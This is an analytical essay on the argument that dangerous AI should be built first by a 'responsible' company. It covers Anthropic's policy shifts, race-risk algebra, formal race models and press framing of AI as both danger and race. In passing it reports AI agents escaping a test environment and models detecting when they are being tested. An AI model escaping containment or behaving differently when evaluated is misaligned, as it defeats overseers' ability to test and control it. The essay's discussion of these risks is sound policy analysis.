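| A third version of the scaling policy that drops the unilateral promise to slow or stop, and a weaker second framework that does not bind internal use of models | The company needs flexibility |
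| A letter to Congress that blamed hacking by Claude on a misconfiguration, the comment "you can't do safety from second place", and a draft bill that would override parts of state law | Anthropic could have handled these better |

The scaling policy is the most damaging item. In 2025 Amodei had offered it to the Council as proof that Anthropic was different, and said its commitments had, "fingers crossed", held up pretty well. Anthropic then dropped the part that would have been hardest to keep. Calvin's list doesn't prove that competition was the cause, but a company needs flexibility about stopping mainly when a rival is close behind. If other companies copied the strict version of the policy, they may also copy the looser one.

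The comment about second place conflicts with Amodei's essay a month later, in which he wrote that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. If Anthropic can't do safety from second place, then any pause that loses it the lead is unsafe, and it could hardly ever justify one.

### Everyone claims the role

The physicist Tegmark describes a camp within AI safety that argues superintelligence is inevitable, so their own group had better build it. OpenAI claimed to be more responsible than Google, Anthropic claimed to be more responsible than OpenAI, and Musk started xAI to build a safer AI than either, though at most one of these companies can be the most responsible. OpenAI (2024) complained that Musk "told us we would fail, started a competitor, and then sued us".

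Their founders are also more likely than most people to be wrong about this. Suppose a hundred capable people each guess how much more careful than Google their own laboratory would be, and some guess too high and others too low. Mostly those who guessed high will start laboratories, so even if they are all sincere, on average they will be less careful than they expected.

One of the companies could still be right. CA23, for example, says Anthropic's current models are obviously better aligned in ordinary ways than OpenAI's. So the objection is a reason to judge companies by how they behave and ignore what they say about themselves, but it doesn't show that they are all equally responsible.

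### The claim benefits the person who makes it

Dave Karpf, who studies politics and the internet, accepts that Amodei is sincere and has a conscience. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that commercial pressure warps good intentions in predictable ways. Amodei's proposals for slowing AI development all benefit Anthropic, he says, and the company will revise them if they get in its way. He also notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public.

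Karpf's main example is Amodei's plan to place outside evaluators inside AI companies. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks have those supervisors because the government requires it. Karpf asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000, so an evaluator who earned a fifth as much as the company's employees would eventually apply to join them. If the company's funders matched the salaries, the evaluators would depend on the people they were checking. He thinks the result would resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at Enron.

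A proposal can help the company that makes it and still be right. If Anthropic already tests its models more carefully than its competitors, a law requiring everyone to do so will favor Anthropic and may also make people safer. Amodei's costly decisions count against the idea that he supports only what pays. He has since proposed that the law require embedded evaluators, which would meet part of Karpf's complaint. But Karpf is right that a company's good intentions can't replace a check it can't remove. Anthropic's voluntary evaluators aren't such a check, because the company could withdraw their access.

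### Responsible before winning, and afterwards

OpenAI began as a nonprofit with no obligation to make money. In 2019 it created a company under the nonprofit's control and capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, saying it needed billions of dollars that it couldn't raise as a charity. It replaced the cap with ordinary shares in 2025. Musk had complained to Altman in 2022 that OpenAI's $20 billion valuation was "a bait and switch", and in his 2024 lawsuit he called the company a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft, according to Fortune (2024).

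Musk's own actions undercut his criticism of OpenAI. When Sutskever wrote in January 2016 that OpenAI should share less of its science as it got closer to AGI, Musk replied "Yup", and he also wanted to run the for-profit version himself. But OpenAI changed because building frontier AI is extremely expensive, which explains the change without blaming anyone. Any other responsible builder would face the same costs.

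A decisive victory might ease the pressure from investors, but it would also ease most of the pressure to behave well. Amodei's race to the top depends on recruits and customers who can go elsewhere, and a company that permanently dominated all its rivals would no longer need to impress either group.

The usual reply is that a builder can bind itself in advance through its charter, its board or the law. OpenAI's experience shows that a company can rewrite its own structure under pressure. A law is harder to escape, but a court can enforce it only against a company weaker than the state. The more completely the responsible builder wins the race, the more everyone else has to rely on its character. Brockman and Sutskever refused to accept that arrangement from Musk.

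### Democracies as the responsible builders

The best-known statement of the national version of the premise is Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. It proposes an "entente strategy", a name Amodei credits to a forthcoming RAND Corporation paper. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, scale up AI quickly and keep advanced chips from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority, and offer to share AI's benefits with countries that supported it. Eventually even its worst adversaries would do better to stop competing and accept the offer. Amodei hopes for an "eternal 1991", in which democracies keep the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union fell.

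In *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, the political analyst Corr (2025) thinks the plan could peacefully end Chinese aggression and censorship, and he wants the G7 and NATO to begin within months. He sees the offer to share as the new and valuable part of the strategy. The offer is also some evidence of good intentions toward people in rival countries. Current Affairs calls the contrast between good democracies and bad autocracies "shockingly simplistic" and objects to giving such power to the American military. But a defender of the strategy only has to believe that democracies would use AI better than a dictatorship would, not that democracies are good.

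Democracies have no obvious advantage in safety practice. Being built in a democracy doesn't make an AI easier to control, and the agents that escaped from a test environment in 2026 belonged to an American company. A free press and employees who can resign in public make failures easier to discover, but the strategy also calls for speed. According to Semafor's January 2026 summary of Amodei's position, democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies and carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. Tegmark (2024) argues in *The Hopium Wars* that supporters of the entente agree that AI could take over and merely predict that they won't be the ones to lose control.

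The democratic case is strongest on accountability. Voters can remove a government, and courts and legislatures can restrain it. Someone who fears a permanent AI-powered dictatorship more than an escaped AI therefore has reason to prefer that democracies lead. However, a democratic government answers only to its own citizens. People elsewhere would live under the coalition's military superiority without a vote on how it was used.

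Democracies can also change once they have the power. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei called it "deeply unclear" whether humanity's political systems are mature enough for AI. According to The Decoder, his central demand was that democracies use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic adversaries. The Decoder also reported that critics point to Anthropic's own $200 million Pentagon contract. Amodei had conceded in 2024 that the struggle between democracy and autocracy inside each country would go on even if the entente succeeded. An "eternal 1991" would have to survive every future election in the countries that led it, and a government that used AI to escape accountability to its voters would still have the coalition's weapons.

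## When building first would lower the risk, and when it would raise it

A company that really is more careful than its rivals can still make a catastrophe more likely by joining the race. Its care matters only if it builds the AI first, but its entry may make everyone hurry even if it loses. The fifth premise of the danger-and-race story is that joining adds less risk than it removes. Simple algebra shows when that is true.

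### The entry condition

Let R be the chance of catastrophe if a rival builds the decisive AI first, and U the chance if we do. Let q be our chance of being first if we enter the race, and D the risk our entry adds by speeding everyone up.

If we stay out, a rival builds it and the risk is R. If we enter, there is a chance q that the risk is U and a chance 1 − q that it is still R, and D comes on top:

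Risk if we enter = qU + (1 − q)R + D = R + D − q(R − U)

So entering lowers the risk only if our chance of winning (q), multiplied by our advantage in safety (R − U), is greater than the danger we add by making others hurry (D).

Suppose the risk is 20 percent if a rival builds AI first and 10 percent if we do, and we have a 30 percent chance of being first. (The percentages here and in the next two examples are illustrations, not estimates.) Entering the race removes 0.3 × 10 = 3 points of risk. If it also adds 5 points by speeding everyone up, the total rises to 22 percent, even though our AI is half as risky as a rival's. We would need a better than 50 percent chance of being first to justify entering. If our AI carried no risk, entering would still lower the total only to 19 percent.

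The same reasoning applies to going faster after we join the race. Raising our chance of being first from 30 to 40 percent removes one more point of risk, so it is worth doing only if going faster adds less than one point.

D is negative if there is a race to the top in which our example makes rivals safer by more than our competition makes them careless. In that case, we should enter even with little hope of winning. R can also include catastrophes other than an AI escaping control. Someone who counts a permanent dictatorship as a catastrophe will set R higher when the rival is a dictatorship, which makes the condition easier to meet.

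Staying in the race is easier to justify than entering it. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, its rivals would not go back to the pace of 2020. Suppose leaving would undo only 1 of the 5 points of risk that entering added in the example. Staying then adds 1 point and removes 3, so it lowers the risk even though entering raised it. An executive's good reasons for carrying on are therefore weak evidence that the company should have been founded.

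### If others might not build it

So far we have assumed that someone else will certainly build the AI if we don't. Suppose instead that the chance of this is 80 percent, and that our entry makes it certain that somebody will build it. Staying out then gives a risk of 16 percent (80 percent of 20), while entering gives 20 − 3 = 17 percent, even if D is zero. With these figures, staying out is safer unless the chance that others will build it is above 85 percent. An executive can therefore be fairly confident that AGI is coming anyway and still raise the risk by helping to build it.

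### Three companies that each expect to be the safest

Suppose three companies are deciding whether to build AI. Each believes that its own AI would carry a 10 percent risk and that anyone else's would carry a 20 percent risk. Each expects a one-in-three chance of being first, and each would add 2 percentage points of risk by speeding up the others. Each calculates that entering would lower the risk by about 3.3 points and raise it by 2, so all three enter.

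If all three companies in fact carry a 20 percent risk, the 6 points added by competition bring the total to 26 percent. If one of them is right that its own risk is only 10 percent, the average is about 16.7 percent and the total is about 22.7 percent. In both cases, one careless company working without competition would have been safer, at 20 percent.

The company that was right about itself lowered the total risk, which would have been 24 percent without it. The other two raised it, and they could not have learned this from their own calculations. If each company knew that only one of the three was right, but not which, it would have no reason to expect its own AI to be safer than the others', and so no reason to enter.

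### A formal model of the race

In these examples, D is a number someone has to guess. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early formal model that derives how far teams cut back on safety when they compete.

Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works.

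A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if another team's does, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. The e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is random, between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is large, capability mostly determines who wins, and when it is small, a team can win by skipping precautions. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own.

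Suppose every team knows how capable the others are. The second-ranked team could overtake the leader by cutting its own safety, but that would make it more likely to cause the disaster itself. The leader can therefore take some precautions, and its safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, e. When e = 1, a lead of 0.2 allows a safety level of 0.2, which still means an 80 percent chance of disaster. Halving the enmity doubles the safety that the same lead allows.

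The model also covers teams that know only their own capability, and teams that don't know even that. With µ set to 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everybody's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

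In the table, adding teams increases the danger except when teams know only their own capability and µ is large. In that case, only weak teams skimp on safety, and the winner of a large field is rarely weak.

The race is safest when nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own, though later work qualifies this. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024), Emery-Xu, Park and Trager point out that states that learn about each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and relax, or that they are close and drastically cut safety. They conclude that a race in which everyone knows everyone's capability is usually less risky than one in which each state knows only its own. Information about whether a rival has stopped also matters. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh study two firms that would each stop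 if the other did. In their model, both may race on until disaster if news of a stop travels too slowly, but not if each sees at once that the other has stopped.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team sets its level of safety according to its capability, its enmity towards other teams and what it knows. No team is inherently more responsible than another, so the model leaves out the difference in character on which the argument for building first depends. Character could enter through enmity, but that could weaken the argument. A builder convinced that a rival's victory would ruin everything has high enmity, and in the model higher enmity leads teams to take fewer precautions.

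### How much a new competitor might add

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) gives rough estimates of how competition affects the risk of catastrophe. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company gains by arriving early but bears only part of the danger its speed creates. In the model, the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent with two companies, 75 percent with three, and 81 percent with four or five.

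In this version of the model, an extra company adds no danger at a given pace of research. The whole increase comes from companies going faster, so it is close to what D stands for. By that measure, the third company adds 22 points. If it had a one-in-three chance of finishing first, it could remove at most a third of the original 53 points, or about 18, even if its own AI were perfectly safe. The comparison is approximate because in Gan's model any company can cause the catastrophe, not just the first to finish.

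In Gan's calculation, a fifth company adds no risk, because four companies already put every available chip into research. A company that joins a crowded field late may therefore have a better excuse than one that joins early. It loses much of that excuse if its own models are an additional source of danger. When Gan includes that danger, the total risk rises with each company, up to the maximum of five that the calculation covers.

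The figures are illustrative, as Gan says, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size. The 75 percent figure comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the strength of competition so that three companies would race at the speed in that scenario.

### When safety research makes the race riskier

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a draft paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), shows how making a technology safer for whoever wins the race can backfire. A careful company might hope to help this way even if it loses. In the paper's model, two states compete to deploy a dangerous technology, and both learn more about it over time. In each period a state can wait, deploy a weaker version that it understands fairly well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. The most powerful version is the most likely both to win and to cause a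 disaster that harms both sides.

A safety discovery makes each version of an AI system less dangerous, but it also makes states more willing to deploy the most powerful version. Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation. In one of their examples, one of two states is ahead, and each regards losing as 30 percent as bad as a disaster. If deploying the most powerful version carries a risk of disaster above about 20 percent, both hold back while the gap between them lasts. If the risk is below about 17 percent, both deploy it immediately. Research that cut the risk from 21 percent to 16 would therefore make a disaster more likely. Once both states are deploying the most powerful version, further safety improvements make a disaster less likely.

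Safety research can still help, and is more likely to when rivals are bitter, because they will deploy dangerous technology whether or not it gets safer. For milder rivalries, Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share results until those results would reduce the danger substantially. Gan finds that companies also respond to safety work by speeding up, but that this cancels only part of the benefit. When every company raises the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 5 to 25 percent, the risk falls from 75 to 54 percent.

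The paper also covers whether a close race is more dangerous than one with a clear leader. A state that is far behind gives up, and one that has caught up can be somewhat cautious. A bitter rival that is behind but could still win by cutting corners is the most reckless. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes similar behavior in people, who were more inclined to choose unsafe development when they were losing a simplified race. The participants had far less at stake than a company or a government. Still, a responsible builder that pulls ahead may push the rival behind it to take more risks, and those risks should be counted in D.

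### Spending a lead on safety

Advocates of speed can accept all of this and still argue that the careful company should move fast now to build a lead, then use that lead for safety work later, when the work matters most. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, say safety work might be better done later because results from weak models may not carry over to strong ones, and strong models can do some of the research themselves. Gan's scenario also fits this argument, since three quarters of the danger falls in the last 3 months of an 18-month period.

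Suppose the careful company is 36 months from AGI and its rival is 39 months away, so it has 3 months to spare. If it works a fifth faster, it could finish in 30 months. As long as the rival doesn't react, the company then has 9 months to spare, which it can use for a pause near the end. The rival's arrival at 39 months still sets the deadline, so the company has no more time overall, but it can do 6 months of its safety work on strong models instead of weak ones.

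If the rival also speeds up by a fifth, it will arrive after 32.5 months. The lead shrinks to 2.5 months, and everyone has 6.5 months less to prepare. The argument therefore holds only if the leader can speed up without its rivals doing the same, which is hard when they can copy its work or when its progress alarms them.

Secrecy might help, but its record is poor. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) summarizes what the philosopher Toby Ord concluded from studying the Manhattan Project. Soviet spies got through the project's security, and Ord expects that the key ideas of AI would leak even under security as tight as that at Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb. Rivals would stay close behind and leave very little time for safety work at the end, so he rejects plans that put it off until then.

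The leader also has to be willing to stop. Self-interest may be enough to make it stop, according to *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which models two firms that care only about profit while knowledge of safety advances at a steady rate. When the risk of disaster is high enough, the leader may run ahead for a while and then pause until safety knowledge or its rival catches up. When the risk is low, both firms race. Pausing is harder to sustain if firms can hide what they have built, because a firm that cheats can gain a large lead before its rival notices.

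AI companies have a mixed record of putting safety ahead of speed. Anthropic gave up some of its lead when it delayed its Mythos-class models. OpenAI promised 20 percent of its computing power to a team that would build an automated alignment researcher, but disbanded the team in 2024. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a report that it never kept the promise. In the RAND collection on the AGI race, Miles Brundage writes that companies used to hold models back for many months, while by 2025 outside testers often had only days or weeks. He attributes some of the change to better safety processes and some to competition. A company that habitually shortens its tests to build a lead will find it hard to stop for six months when that lead is most valuable.

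### Kreps's case for a faster race

The political scientist Sarah Kreps defends speed for a very different reason in her chapter of the same collection. She is mainly concerned about war between states, and she thinks the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when everyone expects powerful AI and nobody knows how close the others are to building it.

Kreps starts from the security dilemma, an idea she takes from the political scientist Robert Jervis. When one state arms to protect itself, others can't tell whether it plans to defend or attack, so they assume the worst and arm too. Kreps thinks this deep uncertainty led the United States and the Soviet Union into repeated crises between 1945 and 1962. AI makes the problem worse because outsiders can't measure progress hidden in code and private data centers the way they can count missiles. A faster route to AGI would shorten the period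 in which states have to guess. AGI might then help governments forecast how a rival would interpret a blockade or sanctions, so that fewer crises would start by mistake.

Her argument depends on several assumptions, most of which she states. She assumes that governments and leading companies can roughly track each other's progress through published tests, computing power in use and similar signs. She also puts full AGI 15 to 30 years away. If that is right, moving faster could remove many years of dangerous uncertainty. Brundage, who wrote at the same time, expected AI to do almost any valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. On that schedule, moving faster would remove little uncertainty and mostly take time away from preparation.

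Kreps's argument seems to depend more on openness than on speed. A fast and open race may well be safer than a slow and secret one, but slow and open development could be safer than both. Kreps recognizes that a state that reveals its progress may lose out to one that hides it, and the temptation to hide is presumably greatest in a race. Her argument also requires the uncertainty to end when AGI arrives. But Rendall and colleagues expect states to disagree about how advanced AI affects the balance of power, and they think an intelligence explosion could shift that balance very quickly. Governments might then know less about each other's strength than before.

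Even if Kreps is right about all of this, building faster lowers the overall risk only if it reduces the risk of war by more than it adds to the risk of losing control of AI, and her chapter does not estimate how much it adds. She also gives no country a reason to be first. She wants governments to treat AGI as shared infrastructure and objects to casting it as the winner's secret weapon.

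## How news coverage joins danger to competition

Researchers have counted news articles that present AI as a race and articles that present it as a danger, but they have hardly measured how often articles do both. The evidence that journalists combine the two comes mostly from reading individual articles, and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 prompted many such articles.

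### Counting the race

In *Mainframes* (2020), CSET searched more than 4,000 articles from 2012 to 2019 for phrases that frame AI as a competition, such as "arms race", "Sputnik moment" and "battle for talent". The articles came from Reuters, Foreign Affairs and Defense One. The number of articles using this frame grew, but their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015.

CSET also recorded whether writers used the frame to explain the state of the world, used it to motivate a change or criticized it. Most used it to explain. In the United States, the people most often linked to motivational uses came from the technology industry, the Senate and the Defense Department, which together build, fund and buy AI. Explanation may be the more persuasive use, though, because a reporter who mentions the race in passing as a fact presents the premise that others will build AI anyway but gives readers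 no reason they could reject.

*Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021) later searched a much larger set of 7.9 million articles that 325 American sources published between 2012 and 2020. Of these, 125,567 mentioned AI, and only 3,207 of those (2.6 percent) used any of the study's four frames.

| Frame | Uses, 2012 to 2020 | Uses in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1,702 | 728 |
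| World without work | 688 | 301 |
| Economic gold rush | 670 | 337 |
| Killer robots | 480 | 96 |

Of the four frames, killer robots is the closest to the danger frame, but it is mainly about autonomous weapons. Its search terms included "existential risk" and "threat to humanity" alongside "laws of war" and "autonomy", so the 480 uses are not a count of articles that warned of extinction. The frame was almost as common as competition in 2015 but was the rarest of the four by 2020.

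About 30 percent of the 1,702 uses of the competition frame (509) came not from journalists but from three services that distribute press releases: PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire. The search looked for words such as "battle" or "competition" within 20 characters of a mention of AI, so a press release about a student "AI competition" could probably have matched. PR Newswire carried 14 times as many uses of the competition frame as of killer robots, while The New York Times used killer robots slightly more often than competition (121 times against 105). Companies may have advertised with danger elsewhere before 2021, but they didn't do it much in their press releases.

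### How newspapers portray the rival

Nguyen and Hekman (2022), in *A ‘New Arms Race’?*, compared 3,055 texts from The Washington Post and the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, using manual reading and an automated search for recurring frames. The two newspapers described similar potential in AI but differed over its risks and conflicts. The Washington Post was more critical, while the South China Morning Post presented AI as a source of economic growth and global influence. One newspaper can't represent a country's press, and an English-language paper in Hong Kong is especially unrepresentative of China's. But the comparison suggests that a newspaper can write about a race without writing about danger.

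Counting words also misses the racism in some American coverage of China. Some articles describe the contest as a clash between civilizations, or repeat old stereotypes of Asian people as devious and robotic. Similar fears surrounded Japan's car industry in the 1980s. These portrayals support the danger-and-race story without adding evidence for it. A reader who thinks the Chinese are incapable of cooperation will conclude that an offer to slow down must fail, whatever China's government is planning.

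### Counting the danger

More recent studies count the harms that journalists write about. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, used a language model to help analyze 42,853 articles from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Existential risks ranked fifth of six categories, after societal risks, legal risks, unsafe content and cognitive risks, in that order. Environmental risks ranked last.

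In a second study, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, the same three researchers looked more closely at six countries, using 31,252 articles (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025). They found that left-leaning American outlets wrote most about socioeconomic and environmental harms, and right-leaning ones about malicious people misusing AI. Misuse is easier to join to a story about a rival than lost jobs or high electricity use, because it already involves an enemy. Right-leaning outlets may therefore have more opportunities to combine the two frames, though the study did not test this.

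Both samples leave out most paywalled articles and end almost two years before the alarm of September 2026. Existential risk would probably rank higher in a sample from that month.

*Disappointment or hype?*, a study of three leading American dailies, found that coverage was mostly cautious but was more positive when developers or vendors were the only people discussing their AI tools. Another study of three newspapers, described in the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, found that all three often compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change. The nuclear comparison suggests both danger and competition, since most readers know the bomb as a possible catastrophe and as something countries raced to build.

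### Both in the same article

The nearest thing to a count of articles that present AI as both a danger and a competition covers The New York Times from 2017 to 2019. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, found an ethics frame in 3,921 of the newspaper's 5,773 articles on AI and a competition frame in 3,957. Together these exceed the total by 2,105, so at least that many articles, more than a third, contained both. But the ethics frame covers bias, inequality, human rights and much else besides safety, so the overlap would include an article on unfair hiring software that also mentioned China.

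The totals also depend heavily on the method. Imbrie and colleagues found the competition frame in The New York Times 105 times in nine years, and Schiff found it in 3,957 articles in three. Schiff must have counted much looser references. Readers can't interpret a figure for how much of the coverage is about a race unless they know what counted as a race.

None of these studies counts the articles that mention both a possible catastrophe and a race, or checks whether the writer uses one to argue for the other. Researchers could do this with a random sample of AI articles from 2022 to 2026, including paywalled ones. Two people would read each article and mark which of the story's five premises it contains, who states them, whether anyone disputes them and what remedy the article mentions. They could also use CSET's distinction between explaining, motivating and criticizing.

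The researchers would have to allow for coincidence. If 10 percent of articles mentioned catastrophe and 20 percent mentioned a race, 2 percent would mention both even if the subjects were unrelated. A result of 6 percent would show that they tend to appear together. The researchers would then need the readers' notes to determine how often articles treated the danger as a reason to win and how often they treated it as a reason to stop.

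### Coxon's resignation

Coxon announced his resignation in seven posts on X on September 8, 2026. He was 27 and had spent three years, mostly at OpenAI, on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. He left Anthropic after only four months, two months before his shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He still held shares in OpenAI.

Coxon's posts briefly summarize the danger-and-race story. He wrote that people at Anthropic understood the stakes but "believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". He objected that a company should need "extraordinary confidence that there are no better trajectories available" before rushing its safety work in this way, and he thought there probably were better ones. American companies might agree to slow down, which he thought had become more likely since the attack on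 Hugging Face. Preventing a global race might require a greater sacrifice, such as a temporary ban on making models more capable.

More than 100 million people saw the posts within days. When the safety researcher Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 with a very similar complaint, his post drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) attributes the difference mostly to timing, because the public had turned against data centers by then. Public support for Coxon from Evan Hubinger and two other Anthropic researchers also helped.

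Lichtenberg also considers an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible simply because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence for or against his warning. Readers who keep seeing the race mentioned as background in news articles may likewise start to treat it as settled.

### How reporters told the story

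Some reporters explained why Anthropic's staff thought they should race. The opening lines of a Semafor brief, *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’* (Chivers, 2026), described Anthropic as racing because it believed it was the only responsible lab. In Fortune, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) gave the same reasoning and called it a "theory", which at least signals that it could be wrong.

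The Associated Press left this reasoning out. It reported that Coxon thought the two companies cared more about beating each other and their global competitors than about safety. Its readers learned that AI was dangerous and that companies were racing, but not that the companies considered racing the responsible thing to do. The companies therefore seemed reckless, and readers could not examine their argument.

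On Wednesday afternoon, MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) carried a version of AP's story that quoted no skeptics. By Thursday morning, the version that Fortune ran, AP's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), had added that skeptics see such warnings as a way to make products seem all-powerful. It also reported that Senator Bernie Sanders had promised a bill to pause AI development. Both versions ended by saying, without citing a source or quoting anyone who doubted it, that the companies were trying to outpace Chinese ones in a race that the Trump administration was keen to win.

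Fortune's headline for the AP story referred to what Coxon saw "in 3 years of working at the lab", but he had worked at Anthropic for four months. AP's explainer of September 14, which ABC7 also ran, wrongly credited Coxon with the estimate of a 10 percent chance of extinction within a decade. His posts give no number, and Axios and Fortune both attribute the estimate to Hubinger.

Coxon's remedies got less attention than his warning. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, published in Fortune, Forlini (2026) complained that he offered no proof and didn't say what anyone should do. She was right that he had revealed no documents and proposed no specific law. But he had suggested agreements to slow down and a possible temporary ban, and CTech mentioned the ban near the top of its report. Readers who hear about a danger but not a remedy have few alternatives to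 the idea that somebody responsible should build the technology first.

One Axios article on the panic said that lawmakers, investors and ordinary people were now asking why "we" were racing toward a technology that its builders feared. It described bioweapons, uncontrollable machines and the odds of disaster, but didn't explain the race. Another Axios report, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, came closer to explaining it by presenting a choice between slowing down at the risk of falling behind and pressing ahead at the risk of losing control. It quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had said on the day Coxon resigned, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause".

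Nobody in the Axios report answered Bessent. The skeptical passage was about the companies' sincerity. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed out that OpenAI had worked to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits.

Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, accepted the reasoning more fully. She wrote in The Next Web that the episode revealed "not hypocrisy but a trap", because a company that stopped would hand the lead to whoever worried least. Many people in the companies do believe this. But it's a trap only if the others would carry on, and Coxon had just said he was optimistic about coordination.

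| Report | Who speaks | What it questions | Remedies it mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nolan, September 9 | Current and former AI researchers | Whether companies can balance safety with selling shares | Voluntary slowing and binding rules |
| Axios on the labs, September 9 | AI researchers, Bessent, Bores | Whether the companies mean it | Restraint imposed from outside |
| Axios on extinction, September 9 | AI researchers | What the odds mean | A ban on superintelligence |
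| AP, September 10 | Coxon, Sanders, a UN official | Whether the warnings are advertising | A pause, a ban and safety guarantees |
| Forlini, September 10 | Coxon, Hubinger, two journalists | Whether Coxon has proof | More specific disclosures |
| ABC7, September 14 | Amodei, Coxon, unnamed experts | How likely a catastrophe is | Better testing and talks with China |

No one in these six reports questions whether Chinese companies would carry on if American ones stopped. Journalists did question the danger and the motives of the people who warned about it. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) even quoted Geoffrey Hinton, who has given odds himself, calling such figures "a wild guess". The danger got more scrutiny because it was the news that week and because a reporter on deadline can find a skeptic about extinction much faster than an expert on Chinese AI policy. AP's explainer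 did mention that Xi Jinping had warned in July that AI must be kept from escaping human control. Xi's remark doesn't show that China would pause, but it gives readers some reason to doubt that Bessent had settled the matter.

### How the two frames can strengthen each other

The more dangerous a technology is, the more it matters who builds it first, because almost everyone would mind a rival controlling something that could kill them. In his remark about pausing, Bessent went on to say that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters". He thought the stakes were high, but he didn't mention extinction, so the remark doesn't show that warnings of catastrophe had raised them. Trump made the link more directly five days later, when he said that winning would help address AI's risks. So officials do reason this way, but the coverage doesn't show whether readers do.

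Having a rival makes stopping look futile. This link has the best evidence because people inside the companies describe it. According to Nolan, Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, wrote that companies keep building partly because they fear "less responsible" competitors. Coxon, who had left the company, gave the same account of their colleagues' thinking as Marks, who was still there. Their agreement is good evidence of what people at Anthropic believe, but it doesn't show that stopping would be futile.

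A warning about AI can also advertise how powerful the product is. Skeptics in AP's coverage make this charge, but AP cited no customer or investor whom a warning had impressed, and AI shares fell during the scare. The link is plausible, but so far little measured evidence supports it.

Developers can then use the race as an excuse to continue. Coxon told Axios that there was sometimes "maybe excessive paranoia" of OpenAI and China, which could help justify pushing ahead, though this is one former employee's hedged remark. Altman gave a clearer example in 2017, when he made an unsupported claim about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" while asking for government money. Such claims can work as an excuse even if the rival isn't close, as long as nobody checks them.

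An experiment could test whether these links affect readers. Researchers would randomly assign people to read about AI as a danger, as a race, as both or as neither, and then ask them how fast companies should build it and how powerful they think it is. People who read about both should favor speed more than people who read only about the race if danger strengthens the case for racing, and less if danger mostly makes people cautious.

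### Questions that test the argument

In September 2025, an Axios interviewer asked Dario Amodei for his p(doom), a question that left unexamined the argument that AI is dangerous and so the responsible party must build it first. A useful follow-up would have been to ask what the odds would be if Anthropic had never existed.

A year later, Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but that he expected pressure to race would eventually make it cut corners. This is more informative than another warning because it counts against the idea that a race to the bottom had already begun at Anthropic, and it comes from a critic with no obvious reason to flatter the company.

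His comment about paranoia deserved the same scrutiny. An interviewer could have asked which Chinese company his colleagues feared, how far behind they thought it was and how they knew. The published article instead discusses models that can detect when someone is testing them, which is alarming but isn't evidence of whether the race is real.

In an interview on September 11, Fortune pressed Altman on who should set limits and whether the leading companies could agree to slow down together, according to Umoh. Those questions bear on the premise that someone else will build it anyway, because an enforceable agreement could make that premise false. But an executive can answer them easily by favoring an agreement he expects never to be signed. He would find it harder to say what his company would do if one rival refused, and for how many months it would be willing to fall behind.

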